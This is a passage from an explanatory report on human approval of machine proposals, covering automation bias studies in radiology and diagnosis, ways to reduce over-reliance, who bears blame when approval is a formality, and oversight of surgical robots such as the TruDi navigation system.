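| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the drop in accuracy from 60 percentage points to 37. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

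These figures also allow a rough calculation of when a radiologist improves on the machine. Very experienced readers corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, but gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of the cases where the suggestion was right. With *p* again standing for the share of wrong proposals, review increases the number of correct ratings only if

*p* × 45.5 > (1 − *p*) × 17.7

which means that the machine must be wrong in more than 28% of cases. For inexperienced readers the threshold is about 51%. If the percentages for very experienced readers stayed the same with a machine that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would rate about 80% of the mammograms correctly, against 95% for the machine alone.

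The percentages would probably change with a better machine, and the calculation counts all errors equally, even though some are more serious than others. Finding a cancer that the machine missed may justify many unnecessary follow-up examinations. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a review that lowers the total number of correct ratings if it catches the most dangerous errors.

The comparison between right and wrong suggestions does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that includes this baseline for diagnostic decisions. Wrong AI advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without advice, while right advice raised the probability of a correct decision by a factor of ten. If they were right more than a tenth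 of the time without advice, that factor must refer to the odds, because a probability cannot exceed one.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses significantly improved the results of less experienced physicians, but not those of specialists. Biased output from the model removed much of the benefit. Less experienced physicians may therefore gain the most from the model's advice but be the least able to recognise when it is bad.

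It is also easier for a physician assisted by a machine to outperform an unaided physician than to outperform the machine alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement.

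### Identifying and labelling

Two experiments resemble an inspector's task, though neither took place in industry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, then received advice and could change their answer. The paper counts a switch to follow wrong advice as automation bias and reports rates of 9.0% and 3.9%. These rates are not directly comparable with the radiologists' higher results, because participants here had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. They also had no chance to make an error of omission.

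The second experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was a randomised study of 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Requiring inspectors to write a report after every override could similarly discourage them from correcting the machine.

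Omissions may become more common as deployers give machines narrower tasks. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) is about AI models that would normally report a hazard but leave it out when their instructions direct them to something else. For example, software told to look for cracks might not report a missing bolt. The paper predicts that a person who trusts the output will not find the hazard independently, but it bases this on earlier research on automation bias, not on a new test of reviewers.

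### What reduces over-reliance

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has the most direct experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think and reduce over-reliance. For example, a loan officer could enter a provisional decision before the score appears. Several screeners whom Lane and colleagues interviewed suggested deciding first in their own work.

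Judging first takes longer. If an officer needs fifteen minutes to judge a file alone and four to check the model's proposal, judging first loses all the time the model would have saved. A lender could require officers to judge first on a random tenth of files, which would also produce the record of first judgements needed to measure errors of commission. People may not benefit equally, since Harvard's engineering school reports that some enjoy analytical thinking much more than others.

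Measuring the benefit requires a comparison group. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, diagnosed them again with a language model's help. Any improvement could come partly from seeing a case twice. Because all the physicians made their own diagnoses before seeing the model's advice, the study also cannot show whether doing so protected them from bad advice.

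Explanations can help if checking them is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as answering the question unaided, and people accepted the AI's answer. For a track inspector, a mark at the point on the signal trace where the software detected a crack would probably be more useful than a paragraph justifying the finding. Most of the work falls to the maker, who has to design evidence that an approver can check quickly.

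Limiting reviewers' workload gives them more time but doesn't ensure that they use it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure as inconclusive. Most studies link automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but it also appears when people have only one. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output may contribute. A limit is therefore most likely to help where reviewers don't have enough time in a shift to check the output properly, though it requires paying for extra reviewers.

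Planted errors could restore some of the motivation that reviewers lose when a machine is reliable. In the earlier example, a reviewer facing one real error in 1,000 proposals needed a reward of more than $1,000 for each error found. If the employer plants enough errors to make one proposal in 50 wrong, and pays for finding those too, a reward of just over $50 is enough. Reviewers also encounter failures early, which may matter because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. These are reasons to expect better review, but a deployer would still have to measure the improvement. Planted errors also take review time away from real cases.

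A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the machine's errors, together they catch three quarters, for twice the labour. The second reader adds nothing if both miss the same errors because the same convincing proposal misled them. MIT Solve's ordinary procedure, which doesn't use AI, protects this independence by having two screeners judge each proposal separately and meet only if they disagree.

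Showing the second reader the first reader's opinion could undo the benefit, even if the second reader never sees the machine's proposal. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The label did not affect the clinicians' accuracy. A surgeon asked to confirm a colleague's approval of a cutting plan may therefore defer to the colleague as readily as the colleague deferred to the software.

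## Can someone be blamed for an approval that was a formality

If reviewers miss a machine's error because they lack time, evidence or the power to refuse, blaming them seems unfair. But it may be hard to find anyone else who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seems to owe an answer for a harm although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

### The argument for a gap

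Applied to a nominal approval, the argument runs as follows.

1. People deserve blame for a harmful act only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it.
2. The nominal approver lacked the knowledge, the control or both.
3. The machine that proposed the act is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame.
4. Nobody else chose this act.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for it.

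The conclusion follows only if we add an unstated premise, that people who did not choose an act cannot deserve blame for it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts of their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Normally a manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because neither party can predict its behaviour. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Its designers cannot eliminate such errors, because the system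 improves by trial and error.

Matthias discusses human approval in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He says an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but nobody would need the machine if experts were available. This objection does not apply to most composite workflows. Hospitals and lenders that already employ experts buy machines to speed up the experts' work, so an expert is present but may have too little time to verify each result.

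In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that its programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the machine had learned to make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer accepted a risk by deploying it, as officers do with artillery, but did not control which target it chose. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

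He accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a time, although he expects the speed of combat to force humans out of the decision. But a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on a display in which software has marked aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is doubtful whether the pilot is responsible. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, describe a similar case, in which a pilot attacks a refugee convoy because drones misidentified it as a military target.

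Both original arguments depend on features that many workplace systems lack. A scoring model with fixed weights does not learn between updates and has no aims of its own. Sparrow himself holds that when a thing has little or no autonomy, any responsibility falls on the person who put it where it could do harm. For a loan score, that would be someone at the lender. If a gap remains, it is because the organisation has divided the work so that approval falls to someone who knows too little, rather than to the people who know more.

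The third premise is hard to dispute for such systems. *Killer Robots* considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, and argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A credit-scoring system does not suffer, so the objection applies to it even if future robots turn out to be different.

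### Blaming the approver

The first premise needs correcting, because ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it. If the premise requires that people "knew or should have known", a surgeon who confirms a cutting plan without reading it meets that requirement, so the second premise is false in her case. The second premise may still be true of an approver who lacked evidence, competence, time or a real alternative.

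One defence of the surgeon is that attention predictably falls when a machine is reliable, so we would be blaming her for an ordinary human reaction. This reduces the blame but does not remove it, because drivers predictably get tired too and we still expect them to stop. A better defence is that the carelessness did not cause the harm. If a signal trace would have looked normal to any inspector, one who never opened it was careless, but this did not contribute to the derailment. The railway can criticise how the inspector works without blaming him or her for the accident.

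Approvers may also be to blame for accepting a role they knew they could not perform. Hart's sea captain was too drunk to steer when he lost his ship, and we blame him because he chose to get drunk. Similarly, a loan officer who agrees to sign 1,000 files a day, knowing that each needs a four-minute check, has chosen a workload that makes it impossible to review them all.

But the captain could easily have stayed sober, whereas the officer might have lost the job, and someone else would then have taken it on the same terms. Many people also learn what a role involves only after starting it. The charge therefore seems fair against a senior surgeon who could turn down an unsafe operating list, but harsh against a junior clerk. Still, even the clerk can usually tell someone that the files are going unread.

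### Blaming those who chose the conditions

A manager who sets a quota of 1,000 files a day has not chosen any particular refusal, so the fourth premise may be true. The argument is weak because it also assumes that people can be blamed only for outcomes they chose. If a haulage manager sets a timetable that drivers can meet only by speeding, we blame the manager for a resulting crash, even though nobody chose it. Managers who set the pace of review often have the knowledge and control that approvers lack.

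In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command makes it possible to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A lender or a railway has a looser hierarchy, but someone in it still sets the quotas.

A manager might answer that they foresaw some errors but not this one. Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases and nobody really reviews its proposals. At 1,000 files a day, about 5,000 wrong decisions will go out in a working year of 250 days. The manager cannot name the applicants affected but can be practically certain that they exist, and not knowing their names does not seem to excuse the manager. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, holding the officer who orders the firing responsible for shells that land off target. He treats autonomous weapons differently because they choose their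 own targets, but that exception does not apply here because a person set the pace of review.

The argument is stronger when several people each contribute a little. One manager raises the quota, another cuts training, and a third buys software that does not display the evidence. Each may reasonably assume that the others' work is sound. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. Each contributor may deserve some blame for a small fault, but their combined blame can seem too little for a serious harm, so this version of the gap is the hardest to close by finding someone else to blame.

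Makers often know that customers will rely on their products more than the manual recommends. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without adequate warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift does. Sparrow holds that a clear warning still passes responsibility to whoever deploys the machine. A maker can therefore defend itself by citing its manual's instruction to check every result.

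The strength of that defence depends on what else the maker told its customers. If the manual requires a four-minute check of each application, but the maker advertised that one officer could process 1,000 a day, a day's checks would take almost 67 hours, so the maker cannot have expected customers to follow the manual and reach the advertised rate. If it advertised 100 a day, the checks would fit into an eight-hour shift, and the warning would be a reasonable defence.

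The organisation as a whole may also be responsible. A lender's modelling team may know that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers, while its branch managers know that officers sign without reading. If nobody has put the two facts together, each employee has some excuse, but the lender could have arranged for them to share what they knew. One objection is that a company does not suffer, so by Sparrow's test it is no more suitable for punishment than the robot. The best answer seems to be that a company acts through people, who can understand a criticism and change the procedure. Still, a penalty may fall on shareholders or taxpayers who did nothing wrong, and blaming "the organisation" may spare a manager who had a choice. Whether the company must pay compensation is a separate, legal question.

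### The moral crumple zone

People usually blame someone for a serious accident, often whoever was at the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who absorbs the blame and thereby protects the technological system. The concept is about misplaced blame and does not depend on a responsibility gap, since other people may well deserve the blame that the operator receives.

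One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information.

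In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

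News reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

After the Uber crash, the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. A preliminary investigation then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own safety features, including automatic braking. The driver may have been watching a video, so she may deserve some blame. But a person who deserves part of the blame can still be a moral crumple zone if she receives nearly all of it.

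Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Press reports and lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the story became public. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. If so, a track inspector is at greater risk than a loan officer, whose mistakes rarely make the news.

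These cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is, and they concern public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. Few of the operators were approving a proposal. A closer parallel is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would approve an automatic lane change by using the turn signal. That small action would make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned.

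### Rules that require a human

Laws and official guidelines can create the same problem on a larger scale. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the leaders who chose the systems to the staff who operate them.

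In Detroit, police arrested a man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had acknowledged that 96% of the system's matches were wrong. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use.

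Green's other main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that changes no sentences is pointless, and if it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

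Improving the reviewers would not fully answer this criticism. Green thinks that some systems, such as facial recognition used for police surveillance, would be unjust even if they were accurate, and that competent review would only make them harder to oppose.

He does not propose removing the human, but he would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wants to adopt for high-stakes decisions. The agency would also have to present evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, from experiments first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would weaken the case for a responsibility gap, since identifiable leaders would have chosen the system and vouched for human oversight of it before it made its first proposal.

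The evidence against human review is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he regards asking people to decide first as promising. These findings are a better reason to test each arrangement than to give up on review. His demand for evidence can readily be applied to a private lender, although his plan for public approval is hard to apply there.

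### Keeping a named person answerable

If approvals carried no names, no approver could become a moral crumple zone, but the people affected would have nobody to ask. Sparrow thinks the relatives of soldiers killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A refused loan applicant has a similar but weaker claim.

An approver can meet that claim without deserving blame. Matthias distinguishes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs from being a fitting target of resentment or praise, and the claim requires only the first. An officer who says "I had 28 seconds and did not open the file" gives a useful answer, because investigators can then turn to whoever set the pace. Being named also gives approvers a reason to check what they are approving and a personal ground for refusing to sign.

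The public may not make this distinction, and Elish's cases suggest that it often does not. Chiodo and colleagues warn against "scapegoating" people for failures in how others designed their role. Recording only the approver's name mostly protects everyone else from blame. A deployer can reduce the danger of unfair blame by also naming the person who set the workload and by letting approvers note what prevented a proper check.

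### Three approvers

Suppose three loan officers at different lenders each sign a refusal of a loan to the fisherman whose winter income the model mistook for his typical income. Any of them would notice the mistake if they read the file, which takes four minutes. Each works an eight-hour day.

| | Hale | Dunn | Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to sign each day | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Time needed to check them all | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
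| Read the fisherman's file | No | Yes | No |
| What happens if the officer disagrees | A colleague reconsiders the file | The refusal goes out anyway | A colleague reconsiders the file |

Hale has time to read the files and would face no penalty for disagreeing, but she never opens them. She should have known about the mistake and could have prevented the refusal with four minutes' work, so she is to blame for it. If the lender's logs show that she has not opened a file for months and nobody has acted on them, her manager shares the blame.

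If Hale had Roy's workload and still read nothing, the case would be less clear. Even a diligent officer could check only 120 of the 200 files, so one who picked them at random would have a 60% chance of checking the fisherman's. Hale would certainly be at fault for reading nothing, but it would be uncertain whether that caused the refusal.

Dunn reads the file, sees the mistake and selects "disagree", but the system sends the refusal in his name anyway. He knew about the mistake but had no control over the outcome, so he does not deserve blame for the refusal, and if the lender blames him, he is a moral crumple zone. Whoever decided that disagreement should have no effect is a better candidate for blame. If the cause was an unnoticed programming error, the blame belongs to whoever should have tested the button. The lender can still assure regulators that a person reviews every refusal, which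 is the false comfort Green describes. Dunn can still tell the fisherman what went wrong. If he has known for a year that the button does nothing and had a safe way to report it, he may be to blame for keeping quiet.

Roy has told her manager in writing that she can check only 120 files a day. The manager tells her to sign all 200. She checks 120 and signs the other 80 unread, including the fisherman's. Her ignorance of what those files contain is not the result of neglect. Because of her protest, the manager knew that the order meant approving files unread, and so deserves most of the blame.

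The remaining charge against Roy is that her signature implies she considered the file. If she could have marked it "not reviewed", she should have done so. If her only alternative was to leave 80 files unsigned and risk dismissal, how much we can expect of her depends on the harm at stake. The lender can reverse a mistaken refusal the following week, which makes her decision to keep signing easier to excuse. A surgeon whose hospital has rejected her protest about an overfull operating list has a stronger duty to refuse, because bone removed by mistake can't be put back.

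## Approving a plan before it is carried out: surgery

Surgeons who approve a robot's plan are in a better position than most approvers because they have years of training, can usually study the plan before the operation, and don't need a manager's permission to reject it. If approval can be substantive anywhere, it should be in surgery. But surgeons approve a plan, and the patient's outcome also depends on what happens between that approval and the last cut.

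### Levels of autonomy

In 2017 Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. The first two columns below show how the surgeon Lenworth Jacobs summarises them in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026). The third column adds what a surgeon approves at each level.

| Level | Division of work | What the surgeon approves |
|---|---|---|
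| 0: no autonomy | A person does everything | Nothing, because no machine proposes anything |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control | Nothing separate, because each movement is the surgeon's own |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon hands over specific tasks | Each task, before the robot starts it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The surgeon selects a strategy and the robot carries it out | The whole strategy, in advance |
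| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes decisions while a person supervises | The use of the robot; after that, the surgeon can only intervene |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot operates without supervision | At most, the use of the robot on this patient |

The Register's *Robo-surgeons, self-driving cars face similar legal, ethical headaches* (2017) describes three medical robots with different degrees of autonomy. The da Vinci system is a remotely controlled tool. A Johns Hopkins University robot designed for retinal surgery cancels the surgeon's inadvertent hand movements. CyberKnife, which treats patients with radiation, creates a plan and carries it out under supervision. Only CyberKnife initiates acts, since the surgeon starts every movement of the other two.

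Most surgical robots have been at the lower levels. Of the 49 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, 86% were at Level 1 and three (6%) were at Level 3 on a similar scale. Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery has now reached Level 4, but he doesn't name a cleared robot at that level. His example of autonomous surgery, a gallbladder removal in 2025, appears to have been a laboratory experiment. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, double the number it had authorised through 2022. These include heart monitors and ultrasound software, so the increase does not show that surgical robots have become more autonomous.

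Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, point out that surgical robots, unlike cars, have no universal standard for levels of automation. They also distinguish three functions of surgical systems: analysing information, planning the operation and carrying it out. A single level can hide how a system divides these functions. One system might devise the plan and leave the cutting to the surgeon, while another might cut by itself but follow the surgeon's plan. The surgeon has a machine's plan to approve only in the first case.

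### From the scan to the last cut

CARLO is a robot that cuts bone with a laser. In *Trusting Robots*, a study of Swiss criminal law, De Snaijer explains that the surgeon plans and programs the robot's movements in advance. CARLO then cuts without further instructions and uses sensors to check whether the operation is going smoothly.

Suppose instead that software proposes the plan for a knee replacement and a robot mills the bone. The example below uses invented numbers.

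1. A scanner images the leg. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the bones and marks landmarks on it, such as the centres of the hip, knee and ankle.
2. The software uses the landmarks to work out the axis of the leg. It proposes an implant size and a set of cuts, including one that takes 9 millimetres off the end of the thigh bone.
3. The surgeon studies the model, chooses a smaller implant, tilts one cut by a degree and approves the result.
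4. In the operating theatre, the surgeon exposes the knee, fixes trackers to the bones and touches 30 points on them with a pointer whose position the system can measure. The software matches these points to the model. This step is called registration.
5. The robot mills away the planned bone, and the trackers allow it to follow small movements of the leg.
6. The surgeon watches throughout and can stop the robot by releasing a button.

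Registration determines where the approved plan ends up in the patient's body. If *p* is a point on the planned cut, measured in the scan's coordinates, the robot cuts at

*q* = *Rp* + *t*

where *R* is a rotation and *t* is a shift. The surgeon approved *p*, but the software calculates *R* and *t* only later, in the operating theatre. If *t* is wrong by two millimetres, every cut is two millimetres out of place. An error in *R* has a larger effect further from the centre of the rotation. One degree displaces a cut by about one millimetre at a distance of 60 millimetres, and by about two at 120. It could also cancel the degree by which the surgeon tilted the cut.

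The software can report how closely the 30 points fit the model, but a close fit does not guarantee a good registration. If all the points lie on one smooth, rounded part of the bone, the model could turn slightly and still fit them. The surgeon can check the registration by touching a landmark that the software did not use for the match and seeing whether the screen shows the pointer at that landmark.

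| Error | Can the surgeon see it when approving the plan? | Another chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The implant is too large | Yes, the model shows it overhanging the bone | Trying the implant before fixing it |
| The software has misplaced a landmark | Only if the screen shows the landmarks | Measuring the leg's alignment during the operation |
| The patient moved during the scan | Only if a warning reaches the screen | Comparing the model with the exposed bone |
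| The registration is poor | No, it has not happened yet | Touching a known landmark |
| Someone knocks a tracker out of place | No | Touching the landmark again |
| The robot departs from the plan | No | Watching the robot and stopping it |

Even a thorough approval of the plan therefore misses half of the errors in the table. A hospital could ask the surgeon to approve the plan on the screen and then, with the pointer on the bone, the registration. The second approval would be quick and would come at the last moment when a refusal would cause the patient only a delay.

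The stop button offers less protection than it seems to. If the cutter advances at five millimetres a second and the surgeon takes 0.8 seconds to notice an error and react, the cutter travels four millimetres in that time. The robot can stop faster at a preset boundary, but it locates the boundary using the same registration as the plan. If the registration is two millimetres out, so is the boundary, and the robot can cut healthy bone without crossing it.

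Under Swiss criminal law, as De Snaijer describes it, the surgeon must define the plan correctly before the operation, monitor the robot during it, and be able to finish without the robot. If the robot cuts away healthy tissue and a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time, the surgeon has not breached the duty of care.

The surgeon must also decide how to respond to a robot's alerts. If CARLO warns that it cannot cut the bone in a certain way, the surgeon may overrule the alert but must document the reason. A surgeon who ignores an alert without understanding it is negligent.

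### Eight gallbladders without approvals

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that operated without approval of individual steps. The robot placed clips and made cuts on eight previously unseen gallbladders outside the body, and succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

The system has two layers. The upper layer plans in language and issues an instruction for the next task or a correction to the current one. The lower layer turns this into robot movements. If the lower layer makes a mistake, the upper layer can issue instructions for recovering, which is some of the work that a supervising surgeon would otherwise do.

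Kim and colleagues call the result "step-level autonomy" because the robot performed one step of a surgical procedure, not the whole procedure. People still had to choose the procedure, supply the organs and set up the equipment. Because the organs were outside the body, nobody had to anaesthetise a patient, reach the gallbladder through the abdomen or deal with a haemorrhage. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect support staff to remain essential even in highly autonomous surgery, for tasks such as positioning the patient and selecting the settings.

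Eight successes are good evidence that the robot can complete this step without help, but they are too few to establish that it is safe. A robot that failed in 30% of cases would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.7<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.058), so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail.

Because the upper layer plans in words, a hospital could restore approval by making the robot wait for a surgeon's consent to each instruction. This would give the surgeon more chances to refuse, but an instruction such as "clip the duct" does not show which structure the robot has identified as the duct. The surgeon would need to see the clip's intended position marked on the camera image. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) already addresses the removal of an appendix inside a living body.

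### The TruDi allegations

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, and surgeons rely on it to decide where to cut. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

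A surgeon who follows this path accepts the machine's proposal, and also relies on the machine as evidence when reading the instrument's position from the screen. An error in the displayed position is more troublesome than an error in the path, because the surgeon would use the same screen to check whether the instrument was on the right path.

Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

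The FDA does not intend these reports to establish causes. They are unconfirmed, and several sometimes describe the same incident. The increase is also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it in ten times as many operations, reports could have risen about tenfold even if the risk per operation stayed the same.

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough had strokes after the same surgeon performed their sinus operations in Texas in 2022 and 2023. Each has sued, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records, which are under a protective order.

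Fernihough also alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before it added the AI, and that the company had set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave this warning. If he did, the case against the company would be stronger, but he would also have had a reason to check the display against other evidence, unless he believed Acclarent had since solved the problems.

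He was also a consultant to Acclarent. Reuters reports that he received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of which related to TruDi. A hospital choosing someone to judge a machine's output would want to know about these payments, though they do not prove that he trusted the system too much.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case* describes an earlier ruling that Acclarent did not have to testify before Ralph sued, because she had not shown why this was necessary. That ruling was procedural and did not decide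 whether the device was at fault.

The recalls are firmer evidence that TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place. According to the FDA's record of a recall that began in September 2023, a version of the software displayed the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong position. The possible consequences included a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA attributed the fault to software.

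In October 2025, Integra began another recall, of 1,198 adapters for attaching instruments. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) reports that the system might not meet its specified accuracy when certain versions of the adapter and the patient tracker were used together.

Neither recall notice lists machine learning as a cause. The first fault involved curettes, whereas Ralph and Fernihough had operations that use an inflated balloon to widen the sinus opening. The second involved particular combinations of equipment, and the notice does not connect them with either patient. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) cites the TruDi recall as an example of the unresolved question of who is liable when a system fails. A recall can help a patient show that a fault existed, but she must still show that it affected her operation.

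### What a careful surgeon would have noticed

The surgeon remains the final decision-maker when a machine gives advice. A surgeon who follows bad advice is not automatically negligent, but is negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised it as wrong. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a 2025 white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the American surgical society SAGES, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

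In the knee operation, a surgeon who approved an implant that visibly overhung the bone would probably fail this test, while one who checked the registration properly but was still misled by the system would probably pass. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool and have expected them to verify critical information independently. That expectation is reasonable if the surgeon has an independent way to check. With TruDi, much may depend on whether a surgeon could have recognised the instrument's true position without the display.

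Surgeons can also risk blame by rejecting the machine's advice. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public suggesting that clinicians who reject an AI's recommendation to depart from standard treatment are no safer from blame if the patient is then harmed. De Snaijer expects that ignoring a robot's directions is likely to be negligent once the robot is an accepted part of good practice and performs well enough. Surgeons may then face pressure to agree with a robot even if their hospital sets no target for agreement.

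A surgeon can breach the duty of care before the operation begins by taking on a task without the necessary skill, which Swiss law calls *Übernahmeverschulden*. Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery* describes a British inquest into the death of Stephen Pettitt after robot-assisted heart surgery in 2015. The lead surgeon had no one-to-one training, had practised only on a simulator and had observed just four relevant operations. De Snaijer cites a surgeon's estimate that it takes 15 operations at the console to become familiar with the da Vinci robot and another 50 to operate it correctly, but no medical organisation's guideline specifies this training.

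Hashimoto and colleagues also want surgeons to be certified to use specific AI tools, with training on the tools' limits and known failures. They suggest that a surgeon who lacks certification and doesn't tell the patient could breach the duty to secure informed consent, even if the surgeon operates competently. A certificate would make competence easier to prove, but it would not show that the surgeon reviewed a particular plan carefully.

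The patient has to approve the operation too. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that the surgeon explain what the machine does, how the surgeon can override it and what the alternatives are. The patient's consent covers the risks the surgeon properly explained, but it does not excuse a surgeon who then approves the cutting plan without reading it.

### The maker's duty to warn

Surgeons can explain a machine's limits only if they know about them. Hashimoto and colleagues say that the developer must warn users about known constraints, such as a patient group on which it has not validated the system. A developer that does not warn them may be liable for harm that follows.

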